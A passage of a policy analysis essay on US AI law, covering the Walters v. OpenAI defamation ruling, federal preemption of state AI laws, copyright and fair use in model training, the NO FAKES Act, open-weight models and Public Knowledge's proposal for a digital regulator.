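Mark Walters, a radio host and gun-rights commentator, lost his defamation suit against OpenAI even though ChatGPT's statement about him was false. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit brought by a gun-rights foundation. It summarised the complaint accurately when he pasted in passages from it. When he supplied only a link, it first replied that it could not open the document. After he tried repeatedly, it falsely described the case as accusing Walters of embezzling from the foundation. Riehl established within an hour and a half that this was untrue.

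The Georgia court ruled for OpenAI on three separate grounds:

1. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as fact. ChatGPT had warned him that it could not read the document, and OpenAI had published disclaimers about errors.
2. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was even negligent. As a public figure he also had to prove actual malice, a harder test that comes from First Amendment law.
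3. Walters admitted that the statement had done him no damage, and he had not asked OpenAI to correct it.

The negligence ruling is the most awkward for Bergmayer. Walters argued that OpenAI was careless to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it invented things, which is close to Bergmayer's complaint that companies were rushing such models to market. The court rejected the argument because it would in effect make OpenAI strictly liable for every error. It also accepted expert evidence that OpenAI led the industry in trying to reduce mistakes. If courts judge care by what is normal in the industry, tort law will do little about unreliable systems when the whole industry releases them.

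However, *Walters v. OpenAI* was an unusually weak case. Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, called the lawsuit "terrible" and noted that Walters had not rebutted OpenAI's expert. A better-prepared plaintiff might persuade another court that industry practice is too lax. Disclaimers may also protect AI companies less in future. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, says that as people come to trust AI, they will increasingly take its answers as fact despite the warnings.

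*Walters* also lends some support to Perault's position. OpenAI defeated a bad claim without a shield, but only after depositions and expert evidence in a case that began in 2023. A startup might have struggled to afford that.

### When Bergmayer would reconsider

Bergmayer wrote that "we can revisit what liability looks like for AI" if the benefits of language models became apparent and the costs of frivolous litigation seemed to be holding them back.

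The benefits are now apparent. In early 2023 Bergmayer thought ChatGPT was mostly "a fun toy" and doubted that Bing's chatbot improved on ordinary search. By July 2026 Tedone was describing people and organisations building generative AI into their everyday activities and business processes, and Google had redesigned its search engine around it.

It is much less clear that frivolous lawsuits are holding those benefits back. *Garcia* was not frivolous, since the judge found most of the claims plausible and the defendants settled. *Walters* is closer to the kind of case Bergmayer had in mind, but OpenAI won it. Large companies have kept expanding their AI products without assurance that Section 230 protects them.

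Perault anticipated a problem with this kind of evidence. Litigation could be doing damage that no one sees, because it is hard to count the features companies never build and the startups nobody founds. He urged researchers to measure that damage. Until they do, Bergmayer has good reason to keep his position, though the success of Google and OpenAI is weak evidence about companies too small to risk a lawsuit. If frivolous suits turn out to be the problem, Congress could make them cheaper to defeat. That would be a better remedy than immunity, which would also block serious claims like Garcia's.

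### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

While Congress debated how to regulate AI, states began to pass their own laws, and some federal politicians have tried to override them with federal law, which is called preemption. Nat Purser, a senior policy advocate at Public Knowledge, has argued for the group against these attempts. Her statements cover state AI laws but not Bergmayer's argument about lawsuits.

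Because states make most tort law, a broad federal override could block lawsuits as well as regulations. The result depends on the words Congress chooses, as Just Security explains. A ban on state "AI laws" would not naturally include the duty to take reasonable care, because that duty applies to everyone. But in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a federal law overriding certain state "requirements" for medical devices also barred injury suits under state tort law. The presumption against preemption in areas that states have traditionally governed, which Hung (2026) considers in relation to AI, favors allowing lawsuits.

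In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to put a moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. It would have blocked most AI laws in any state it applied to, according to the Center for American Progress (2025), and could have lasted ten years. The Senate rejected the moratorium 99 to 1 in July. Goldman wrote while the bill was pending that the moratorium might stop suits like Garcia's, depending on the final wording.

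Supporters then tried to add a moratorium to the annual defence bill, while the White House prepared an executive order against state AI laws. After a draft of the order leaked, Public Knowledge called it "illegal and illogical". Purser accused Congress of trying to slip "soundly rejected" moratoriums into must-pass legislation. She agreed with President Trump that the country needs a single federal standard for AI, but argued that only Congress can enact one and that the president cannot override state laws by executive order.

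Trump signed the order in December 2025. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and moved to withhold broadband and other federal money from states with "onerous" AI laws, according to CSIS's *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership*. The Institute for Law & AI had examined the draft and doubted that many state laws would be vulnerable without new federal regulation. It noted that companies could already challenge state laws that conflicted with federal rules, and it knew of no such suit against the most notable AI laws.

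The order does not displace ordinary tort law, because it directs federal agencies to act against state AI laws, and a private negligence suit does not depend on such a law. It is less clear whether the White House's later proposal for legislation would displace tort law, because it uses terms such as "undue burden" that, as Just Security points out, have no established meaning in preemption law. A company could argue that a large jury award is such a burden. In March 2026, Purser criticised the administration in *Preemption Isn't Governance. We Need a Federal Framework for AI* for putting the industry's worries about differing state rules first.

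A House discussion draft from mid-2026 (GAAIA) would create part of the federal framework that Purser wants. The Institute for Law & AI considers it the best attempt so far to design such a framework for the most advanced AI systems. For three years, the draft would override state and local laws that specifically regulate AI model development, such as California's transparency rules and New York's safety requirements. Negligence, product liability and defamation law do not specifically regulate AI, so under that wording Garcia and Walters could still have sued.

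## Copyright, deepfakes, market power and a digital regulator

Copyright suits fall outside Section 230, but copyright law raises its own questions about who made an AI output. Bergmayer addressed them at a US Copyright Office listening session on AI on May 17, 2023.

### Who owns AI-assisted work

Bergmayer (2023) said in his opening remarks that using AI tools had changed his mind about them. He had expected poor remixes of existing work, which would not merit copyright unless a human was involved in making each one. After seeing what artists could do with the tools, he concluded that those artists deserve protection. In his view, any rights belong to the user. Adobe does not own what people make in Photoshop, and he thinks OpenAI and the image-generation company Midjourney have no better claim to what their users make. A company also cannot use its terms and conditions to change who the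 legal author is.

The user's rights may be narrow. One photographer cannot stop another from photographing the same subject, and Bergmayer thinks one user of an AI tool cannot stop others from using it in a similar way. Sometimes the user may have no rights at all, because the Copyright Office treats the AI-generated elements of a work as unprotected. In *Comments of Public Knowledge*, submitted to the Office in October 2023, Bergmayer's colleagues Nicholas Garcia and Meredith Rose called this legally sound but hard to enforce, because most works will mix human and machine contributions. They thought a separate right for AI-assisted work, lasting perhaps five or ten years, was worth exploring.

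Bergmayer's Photoshop comparison is compatible with "Sorry Sydney", although treating an image generator as just the user's tool makes Miers's early argument that the user creates the output look stronger. Copyright depends on which human supplied the creative expression, while Section 230 protection depends on whether the company was responsible even "in part" for the information. A company can therefore be partly responsible for a false sentence that nobody owns. The comparison still understates what a generator contributes, since a traditional drawing program does not paint a castle when someone types the word.

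### Near-copies and shared styles

Bergmayer said courts don't need a new test for whether an AI output infringes copyright, because they already have "substantial similarity". Under that test, a court decides whether one work takes too much of another's protected expression.

Suppose a user asks for a detective in the rain, and the generator returns an image almost identical to a still from a film in its training data, with the same pose, framing and lighting. A court can compare the two pictures and find them substantially similar without knowing how the model works. If the generator instead returns a different detective in a different street, with only the film's neon colours and deep shadows in common, the image shares only the film's style, which copyright does not protect.

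The test works well in both cases, but Bergmayer oversimplified it by saying that an output infringes if it is substantially similar to a work in the training data. A close copy can still be lawful, for instance as a parody. A harder case, between the two, is a generated image that puts the film's recognisable hero into a new scene. It may infringe even though it matches no frame, because copyright can protect a character. Bergmayer also did not say whether the user or the company should pay when an output infringes, which matters most if the user had never seen the film.

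Bergmayer warned that letting people own general styles would be a mistake with wide consequences. Garcia and Rose gave three reasons against it: artists have always imitated one another, the law already forbids passing off an imitation as the artist's own work, and courts could not administer a right in style. They accepted that AI makes imitation faster and spreads it further, but did not think this called for new legislation. An illustrator who loses commissions to a machine that can produce thousands of imitations might reply that the harm comes entirely from its speed.

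Garcia and Rose's better answer was that copyright is the wrong remedy for lost work. They preferred labour law, competition policy and a stronger safety net, and pointed to the Writers Guild of America, which had used a strike to negotiate limits on AI in film and television writing. Bergmayer had opened his remarks by supporting the Guild. He expected AI to displace workers and wanted any response to include those with no plausible intellectual property claim.

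### Training and fair use

Comparing outputs with existing works does not settle whether a company may copy millions of works to train a model. Bergmayer does not address that question in his remarks, so Public Knowledge's position on it comes from Garcia and Rose.

They treated assembling a training dataset separately from training on it. Assembling a dataset can involve copying whole works, but they thought this was generally fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. In the Google Books litigation, Google scanned entire books but showed readers only snippets. In *Sega v. Accolade*, a games company copied Sega's software to learn how to make compatible games. Both companies won because they had copied for a new purpose.

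Garcia and Rose argued that training itself does not need a fair use defence, because it resembles reading a book and leaves no copy in the model. As evidence, they noted that the image model Stable Diffusion takes up 4 gigabytes, while the smallest version of the dataset they linked to it contains around 80,000 gigabytes of images. The model is too small to hold all those images, but it could still hold some of them. Garcia and Rose claimed only that an "ideal model" would be unable to reproduce its training data reliably.

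Their argument about the market has a similar weakness. They said AI models do not replace the works they train on, but in the same comments they warned that AI lets entertainment companies flood a crowded market with cheap alternatives.

The Copyright Office took that danger seriously in its May 2025 pre-publication report on AI training. It concluded that some training is fair use and some is not. In its view, companies go beyond established fair use when they use vast numbers of works commercially to produce content that competes with those works, especially if they obtained the works illegally. The Office also rejected the comparison between AI training and human learning.

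Three federal trial judges reached different results in 2025. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, the judge rejected fair use for a legal research tool that was trained partly on the publisher's material and competed with it. The tool was not generative AI. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training a language model on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated books was not. Anthropic later agreed to settle for $1.5 billion. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to their market. But he thought that better evidence of AI works flooding the market would often defeat a fair use defence.

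*Bartz* and *Kadrey* support Garcia and Rose's conclusion more than their reasoning. Both judges analysed training as a use that needed the fair use defence, not as an activity that, like reading, falls outside copyright. In *Bartz*, the source of the copies also mattered, whereas Garcia and Rose had assumed that datasets generally consist of publicly accessible material.

They did want creators to have more control than copyright gives them. They argued that AI companies should honour requests to leave a work out of training, but should not need permission in advance. They also wanted developers to publish their full training data unless it was sensitive.

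### Deepfakes and the NO FAKES Act

A deepfake can do great damage to the person it imitates without copying any protected work. Bergmayer told the Copyright Office that the law must deal with convincing deepfakes without making parody and criticism of public figures legally dangerous. He also said that protection must not be limited to celebrities and public figures.

State law often fails the second of these. Many states let people sue over the use of their name, face or voice, but Garcia and Rose observed that these laws generally protect only people whose likeness has commercial value. They therefore broadly supported a new federal right against digital replicas, which are realistic computer-made imitations of a real person's face, body or voice. They left open how long the right should last, whether people could transfer it, and how far platforms should be liable.

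Public Knowledge has since opposed the main bill to create such a right, the NO FAKES Act. In a joint letter, Public Knowledge (2024) and four other groups distinguished commercial harm, such as a cloned singer's lost income, from harm to people's dignity and harm to democracy. They doubted that one law could address all three.

Senator Chris Coons introduced the current version of the bill in May 2026. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it by voice vote on June 18, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026), although several senators said it might chill free speech. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reported that Ted Cruz, one of those senators, blocked it on the Senate floor on September 30. TikTok, YouTube and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA support the bill. Public Knowledge has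 opposed it, although its donors include TikTok and Google, which owns YouTube.

The bill's text is consistent with Bergmayer's first limit. The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), the version the committee approved, exempts genuine commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody, unless the replica depicts sexually explicit conduct. The danger comes from the bill's procedure for removing material.

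Suppose a satirist posts an AI video of a senator singing about a broken promise, and the senator sends the platform a notice demanding its removal. To keep its protection from liability, the platform must take the video down as soon as feasible. A platform built around users' uploads must also remove matching copies posted later. To request the video's return, the satirist must sign a counter-notice in person before a notary, give an address that the platform passes on to the senator, and agree to be sued in federal court. Even then, the platform does not have to restore the video. If it chooses to, it must wait at least 14 days, and an election may be over by then.

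The bill discourages abuse by making anyone who sends a notice without considering in good faith whether the material is parody liable for at least $25,000. But the satirist may have to sue to collect it, and the platform has little reason to take the satirist's side. A platform that reasonably believes a video is not a digital replica owes only actual damages if a court disagrees, but this limit does not cover a reasonable belief that a replica is a parody. Public Knowledge signed a coalition letter against the bill that made this point. EFF, another signatory, warns of penalties of up to $750,000 per work, though under the committee's text that maximum applies only to platforms that have not made a good-faith effort to comply. Platforms that have made that effort would owe $25,000 per work, or the actual damages and profits if these are greater.

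An earlier coalition letter, from the Center for Democracy and Technology (2025), used a parody posted by President Trump to show how the removal system could suppress political speech. Public Knowledge joined it, according to the group's *Letter to Senate Judiciary on NO FAKES Act* (2025). The sponsors later added the counter-notice procedure to protect free speech, according to Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office in *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*. The procedure is an improvement, but it requires a visit to a notary, which is a lot to ask of someone who posted a parody.

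The bill comes closer to satisfying Bergmayer's second limit, because it gives the right to every individual, famous or not. Rose nevertheless complained, in a Public Knowledge statement about a Senate hearing on an earlier version, that Congress had heard only from the entertainment industry and was treating private citizens as "D-list celebrities". The committee's text meets some of the demands she made on their behalf:

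| What Rose asked for | What the 2026 text provides |
|---|---|
| Effective tools for removing deepfakes, especially intimate ones | Removal after a notice, with no parody or news exemption for sexually explicit replicas |
| Protection against bad-faith removal demands | Counter-notices and penalties for false notices |
| A reasonable term after death | 10 years, renewable in five-year periods up to 70 years if the likeness remains in authorised public use |
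| Automatic return of rights that people sign away | A 10-year limit on most licences for living adults, and no outright transfer during life |

The coalition letter that EFF describes warns that a background actor could still lose control of their face for years by signing a release on set. The 10-year limit makes that less serious but does not prevent it. Garcia and Rose had also worried about "digital doppelgangers", AI-generated people who happen to look like someone real. Famous people keep an advantage here, because the bill exempts anyone who distributes a purely coincidental likeness from liability if the real person is unknown or the likeness has no commercial value. A star could still sue, although coincidence is less believable when the face is famous.

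A provision in the bill would classify it as an intellectual property law, so Section 230 would not block suits under it. But the bill would not make a company liable just for offering a general-purpose image generator that someone else uses to make a replica. A plaintiff like those suing xAI over Grok's images would probably have to show that the company itself distributed the image, or designed or promoted the tool for imitating particular people.

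### Open-weight models and market power

In March 2024, Bergmayer and two colleagues argued in *Comments of Public Knowledge* (Garcia, Bergmayer and Phillips, 2024) that open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, help small companies compete. They submitted the comments to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency that was studying these models. Only a few firms can afford the computing power to train the most capable systems from scratch, and the largest technology companies also hold large amounts of user data. A newcomer that starts from an open-weight model avoids the most expensive stage of training.

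Their historical example is the Bell System, the telephone monopoly, which settled an antitrust case in 1956 by agreeing to license its patents to competitors. This opened up 7,820 patents, and small, young companies built new products on them. Garcia and colleagues acknowledged that the patent licensing was not the only thing that limited Bell's power. The same caution applies to AI, because a startup with free model weights still needs computers to run the model and a way to reach customers, and it may have to get both from the companies it hopes to challenge.

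Garcia and colleagues wanted regulators to ask how much danger an open-weight model adds to what people can already do with closed models and older technology. For example, someone could create disinformation with an open-weight model, but also with Photoshop. This comparison is sensible, but it does not show that the added risk is small. Garcia and colleagues moved too quickly from recommending that regulators measure "marginal risk" to asserting that open models generally pose "only marginal risks". The added risk depends on what a particular model can do, and a developer cannot recall the weights once people have downloaded them.

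They also thought openness makes companies more accountable, because outsiders can test an open model for bias and security flaws. Publishing only the weights is not enough for this, and they compared it to giving away a finished program without its source code. They wanted developers to also release documentation, code and information about training data.

Responsibility for harm would depend on who could best prevent it. A developer may be best placed to correct a bias built into a model, while a company that deploys the model should check that it is safe and lawful for its purpose. If neither can prevent misuse without severely limiting a general-purpose tool, the authorities should pursue the person who misuses it.

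The comments also qualify Bergmayer's opposition to a liability shield. He and his colleagues wanted AI developers to meet a higher standard than the software industry, which has long used licence terms to disclaim responsibility for defects. But the developer of an open model that passed safety tests before release would have met its duty of care, and would then face the more lenient rules for ordinary software. A developer who skipped certification would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable harms.

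This differs from Perault's temporary immunity because developers would have to earn it. It could still work against the competition that Bergmayer and his colleagues want. If testing is expensive, a large company will pay for it, while a hobbyist must choose between the expense and strict liability. Bergmayer and his colleagues said that regulation should account for a developer's size and resources, but they did not say how certification would do so. Someone would also have to write the tests and update them as models change.

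### Why Public Knowledge wants a digital regulator

Bergmayer had already told the Copyright Office that courts and targeted statutes would not be enough. He listed problems that overlap with copyright but are not mainly about it, including job losses, low-quality AI pages cluttering the web, and consumers paying for AI work passed off as something else. These added to older, unsolved problems of privacy and competition. He wanted Congress to create an expert digital regulator to deal with them, but did not describe it in detail.

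The *Digital Regulator Proposal* (2024), from Bergmayer's colleagues at Public Knowledge, argues that antitrust cases take years and bind only the companies in court, while a statute written for particular services can become obsolete or miss new ones. An agency could make rules for every platform and revise them. It would protect consumers from companies of all sizes but impose stricter competition rules on the largest. It would also oversee privacy on platforms and make it easier for people to take their data to a competitor. Garcia and Rose would let an AI regulator audit sensitive training data confidentially when a company could not safely publish it.

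Public Knowledge developed the plan further in Feld and Macpherson's 2025 paper, *Building the Digital Platform Commission*. They proposed an independent body with "broad powers in regard to competition, consumer protection, and research", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Public Knowledge Pushes for Digital Platform Regulator* (2025). The research powers matter because outsiders know little about how platforms work. The Institute for Data, Democracy, and Politics' *Imagining a New Digital Regulator* (2026) reports that the commission would conduct its own studies and give academics and civil society groups access to data. It would cover both platforms and AI tools.

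Public Knowledge wants an agency that can adapt. In an earlier submission to the NTIA, quoted by Garcia and colleagues, it argued that many early internet laws failed because their drafters viewed the technology too narrowly and wrote rigid rules, and that where lawmakers did nothing, commercial surveillance and addictive design took hold. Public Knowledge has also asked for government investment in public AI systems, protections against bias, and attention to both present harms and speculative future dangers. In its March 2024 comments, it proposed keeping specialist regulators for fields such as medicine and adding a central AI body.

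One objection is that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the FCC already do some of this work. Public Knowledge replies that the FTC lacks specific experience of platforms and tends not to act in advance, while an expanded FCC might favour the telecommunications networks it has traditionally regulated. Public Knowledge would leave the powers of both agencies and the states intact. That protects the public if one agency fails to act, but it does not settle what a company should do when two agencies give it conflicting instructions. *New Digital Regulator Summit 2026* (Lenhart and Ramzanali, 2026), a research agenda, still lists the handling of such overlaps as an open question.

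Delay is a harder problem for Public Knowledge, because speed is one of its main arguments for an agency. Congress would have to pass a law, and the agency would then have to hire staff, consult the public and defend its rules in court. Rules can also change with the government. The FCC repealed its own net neutrality rules in 2017 after fraudulent public comments flooded the proceeding, and Garcia and Rose fear that AI will make such fraud harder to detect. An agency may still be faster than a series of antitrust cases, but it would be too slow to replace tort law for people whom chatbots are harming now.

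A new digital regulator could also be captured, meaning that it comes to serve the AI companies it oversees. Public Knowledge has the same worry about the FCC and the networks. The risk may be even greater with AI, because the group itself notes that few people have the necessary skills. The regulator would have to recruit from that small pool, and many of its staff could expect to work for the companies afterwards. Public Knowledge's main safeguard is again to leave the FTC and the states free to act. This would not prevent capture, but it would limit the damage, especially if injured people could also still sue.
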